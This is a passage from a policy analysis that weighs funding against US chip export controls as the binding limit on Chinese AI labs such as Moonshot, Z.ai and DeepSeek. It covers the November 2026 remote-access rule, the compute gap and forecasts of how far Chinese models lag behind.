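Lack of money limits small Chinese startups long before export controls do. The median Chinese AI funding round in 2026 was $7.4 million. Renting one Nvidia B300 chip cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October, according to index figures in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that price, the median round would rent about 110 chips for a year, with nothing left for salaries. Ten times the money would rent about 1,100, if the startup could get a license for that many.

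The need to pay salaries also supports Yap's view, because a lab with more money can hire people immediately. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* describes China's supply of AI researchers as well funded and able to renew itself, so a lab that pays enough should find them. But the new researchers will need compute for their experiments.

Memory prices are weaker evidence. Yap cites CXMT's refusal to give even Huawei a discount, but a supplier can refuse discounts only when buyers want more memory than the industry makes. A richer startup could outbid a poorer one, but total supply would stay the same until chipmakers built more factories.

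Labs also need more money when good chips are scarce. In June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, David Feith said Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. A lab that replaces Nvidia chips with Huawei's therefore has to buy several times as many, along with the buildings, cables and electricity to run them. Part of the apparent funding gap comes from the export controls, which raise the labs' costs.

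A July 2026 commentary in Caixin Global blames China's weak AI investment on controls on advanced chips, cautious capital markets, and a long property slump that has lowered expected profits. It adds that Chinese companies have less reason to automate because labor is cheaper. More venture capital wouldn't remove that last obstacle, which is weaker demand for AI from customers.

### The case for chips

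The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It partly relaxed the rules on January 13, 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's memo *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Until then, the government's default was to refuse licenses for Nvidia's H200, a chip just below the best available. It now reviews applications case by case.

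A US license doesn't help a Chinese company if Beijing objects, as ByteDance found with some high-end chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes Beijing's policy as a deliberate sacrifice, going without American chips now to make China's own industry self-reliant. More venture funding wouldn't change either government's decision.

Chinese chipmakers can't yet fill the gap. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, makes deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's output:

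| Year | Huawei AI chips | Computing power as a share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 2% |

Huawei's output doubles in 2027 but halves relative to Nvidia's. If Huawei's chips stay equally powerful, Nvidia's output grows about fourfold that year. The comparison shows that Huawei alone can't replace Nvidia by 2027. It doesn't measure China's total compute, because it leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already own.

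The quality of Chinese chips is a problem as well as the quantity. Feith testified that Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which had then been on sale for three months, was still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. He warned that Nvidia's lead could widen to 17 times by 2027.

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's leading developers have repeatedly named limited access to compute as a core constraint on competing at the frontier. This may partly reflect a lack of money to buy compute, but DeepSeek and Moonshot had more offers of funding in 2026 than they could accept.

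### The rule of November 19, 2026

Renting chips was the largest legal way around the export controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Wiley, traces this option to 2009. That year, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, decided that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed the decision in 2014. A Chinese lab could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that no one could legally ship to it in China.

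BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the restrictions on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, sets out how it works:

- A supplier needs a US license if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. Foreign subsidiaries count as Chinese if their ultimate parent company is.
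- The license requirement begins at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation. Data centers that share work over a network count as one.
- The rule also applies when the owner of chips already abroad starts using them for Chinese customers above this limit.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a license whoever the customer is, with an exception for qualifying American companies.
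- Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that don't may face export restrictions themselves.

The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). That is too few to train a leading model. Kimi K3's final training run would have taken between 20 months and more than three years on that many H100s, under the same assumptions as the estimate of its cost.

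The limit matters less for serving users than for training models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips to run Kimi K3, so a data center below the limit could still run several copies. A company could also spread its users across many sites, but it can't easily split a large training run that way.

BIS can grant licenses, so the rule is not a complete ban. The rule could also change after public comments close on January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster expects companies to question the limit and the way it adds up linked sites, and thinks some of the government's claims about past rentals are open to challenge.

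The same rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad, which threatens part of the domestic supply that Chinese labs would need to replace rented Nvidia chips.

### What has happened since

A week after the rule took effect, The News International reported that Moonshot had canceled a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data center. The deal would have cost less than 6% of the money Moonshot raised in the first half of 2026. The company could easily have paid, so the rule is most likely why it pulled out.

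The price of renting a B300 for an hour fell by 7%, to $7.19, between the end of October and November 24, while Asian data centers looked for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The price probably fell partly because many Chinese labs could no longer rent the chips, which suggests that price was not their main obstacle. But a 7% change over a few weeks is small and could have other causes.

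The US government has also added seven Southeast Asian companies to its trade blacklist, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying Chinese customers. Such enforcement makes smuggling and disguised rentals riskier, even for a lab that can afford them.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, from six months to a year or more, if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times, which cites unnamed people familiar with the matter. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind US models when Moonshot published its weights. If every major release started two months behind and the gap then grew by a day each day until the next one, the gap would average five months with a release every six months and eight months with a release once a year. Assuming that yearly models would also start two months behind favors Moonshot, because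 each would have to improve twice as much to do so.

Z.ai has also delayed GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One source blamed the delay partly on American labs' better defenses against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai could have sold shares to pay for more compute, but the money wouldn't have restored its access to American models' answers.

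### The nine-month forecast

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, warns in the headline that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind and blames both export controls and the crackdown on distillation. DeepSeek's researchers gave the same figure in an internal estimate in October, but for distillation alone. They put their lag behind the best American models at roughly three to six months and thought it could grow to nine if they lost access to distillation completely.

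This estimate predates the November rule, so it probably doesn't include the loss of rented chips. It is also a worst case for distillation, since no lab can block every attempt. Anthropic said in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, but the number it missed is unknown.

The estimate is plausible. If the compute needed to match a given model falls tenfold each year relative to what the follower has, then by the simple formula for the lag, a follower nine months behind has about a sixth of the leader's effective compute. A follower three to six months behind has between a third and just over half. That difference would make distillation equivalent to multiplying a lab's compute by two to three, slightly less than Epoch AI's "several times".

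A nine-month lag would end the recent narrowing of the gap, but it would not be unusual. Chinese models have trailed US models by as much as 14 months since 2023.

Losing chips could add to this. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement, including an end to H200 exports, would double the American lead in computing power in 2027, from six times China's to 12 times. If a leading lab's disadvantage also doubled, the formula would add about three and a half months to its lag, even if distillation continued. The added lag would take time to appear because labs already have models in training.

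tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China can do with its own compute, talent and data from what it gets from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips and distillation, but also training environments that Chinese labs buy. Money would help directly with the training environments. It does much less for a lab that American companies refuse to serve.

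### Why Epoch AI expects little narrowing

In April 2026, seven months before the rule, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two to three years. It cited export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production quickly, and it expected American labs to get data centers that each cost tens of billions of dollars and contain millions of chips. It also quoted Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, who had said the gap might be widening.

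Epoch AI was less certain about the longer term, because Chinese labs might rent or smuggle more chips and domestic production is more likely to catch up as time passes. The rule has made renting or smuggling more chips less likely, so the forecast now depends more on Chinese chipmakers.

Another uncertainty is how much AI speeds up AI research. A lab with more compute can run more copies of its best model to do research. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stays the same.

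Similar forecasts have been wrong before, at least on timing. In July 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) wrote that the capability gap should widen if technical trends continued and export controls increasingly held China back. By measures based on public models, the gap narrowed over the following year. But Washington loosened its policy on the H200 that year and left overseas chip rentals legal, so the prediction didn't get a fair test. The new rule will test it better.

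### Reasons the gap might stay small

Chinese labs may find ways to need fewer chips. On November 23, while GLM-5.5 was delayed, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion, roughly three or four times its size. If outside tests confirm this, the design would save memory and probably compute, but American labs can adopt good designs too.

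Chinese chip production may also grow faster than CFR expects. Futurum forecasts that China will be self-sufficient in memory chips in 2027 or 2028, which would remove one bottleneck for Huawei and its competitors, though they would still need enough advanced processors. In Rhodium Group's strict scenario, the American lead in computing power reaches 17 to 1 by 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but falls to 5 to 1 if it grows fast. Even fast growth would not help Chinese labs much in 2027.

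Washington might not enforce the controls strictly. In Rhodium Group's other scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, and the US lead peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 before falling to either 5 to 1 or 3 to 1 by 2030. Rhodium Group considers a muddle between the two scenarios most likely. Money would matter more under looser controls, because labs could spend it on compute again.

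American companies may also have invested too much. Caixin Global's commentary compares the boom with the dot-com bubble and notes that AI capital expenditure accounted for nearly half of US economic growth in the first quarter of 2026. If American spending halved while Chinese spending held steady, the ratio of American to Chinese spending would fall from about 6:1 to 3:1. But American companies would keep the chips they had already bought. A crash would probably also make compute cheaper to rent, but that would help Chinese labs only if they were allowed to rent it.

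### What to check in 2027

The predictions in the middle column come from the forecasts above and assume strict controls. Most of the predictions in the last column follow from the argument that money is the main limit.

| What to check | If chips are the tighter limit | If money is the tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's next major model, counting from Kimi K3.1 Pro | Late October 2027 or later | Around late April 2027 |
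| Lag of the best Chinese models | Up to nine months, or more if labs lose both chips and distillation | Three to six months, or less for labs that raise a lot of money |
| US lead in computing power | About 12 to 1 | No more than 7 to 1 |
| Huawei's output of computing power | About 2% of Nvidia's | Well above 2% |
| DeepSeek's use of its $22.4 billion | Cash left unspent, or much higher prices for the same compute | Compute grows almost as fast as spending |

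Although the lag is the easiest of these to look up, it is the hardest to interpret. It could grow because Chinese labs lack chips, because American labs block distillation, or because AI speeds up research most at the labs with the most compute. It could also shrink because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release their best models.

DeepSeek's accounts would be more informative, because it has the money that Yap says Chinese startups lack. If it lists in Shanghai in 2027, its prospectus should show how much it spent on compute and how much cash it had left. If it plans a gigawatt of capacity and has billions in cash but still can't get the chips, more funding would not solve its problem.
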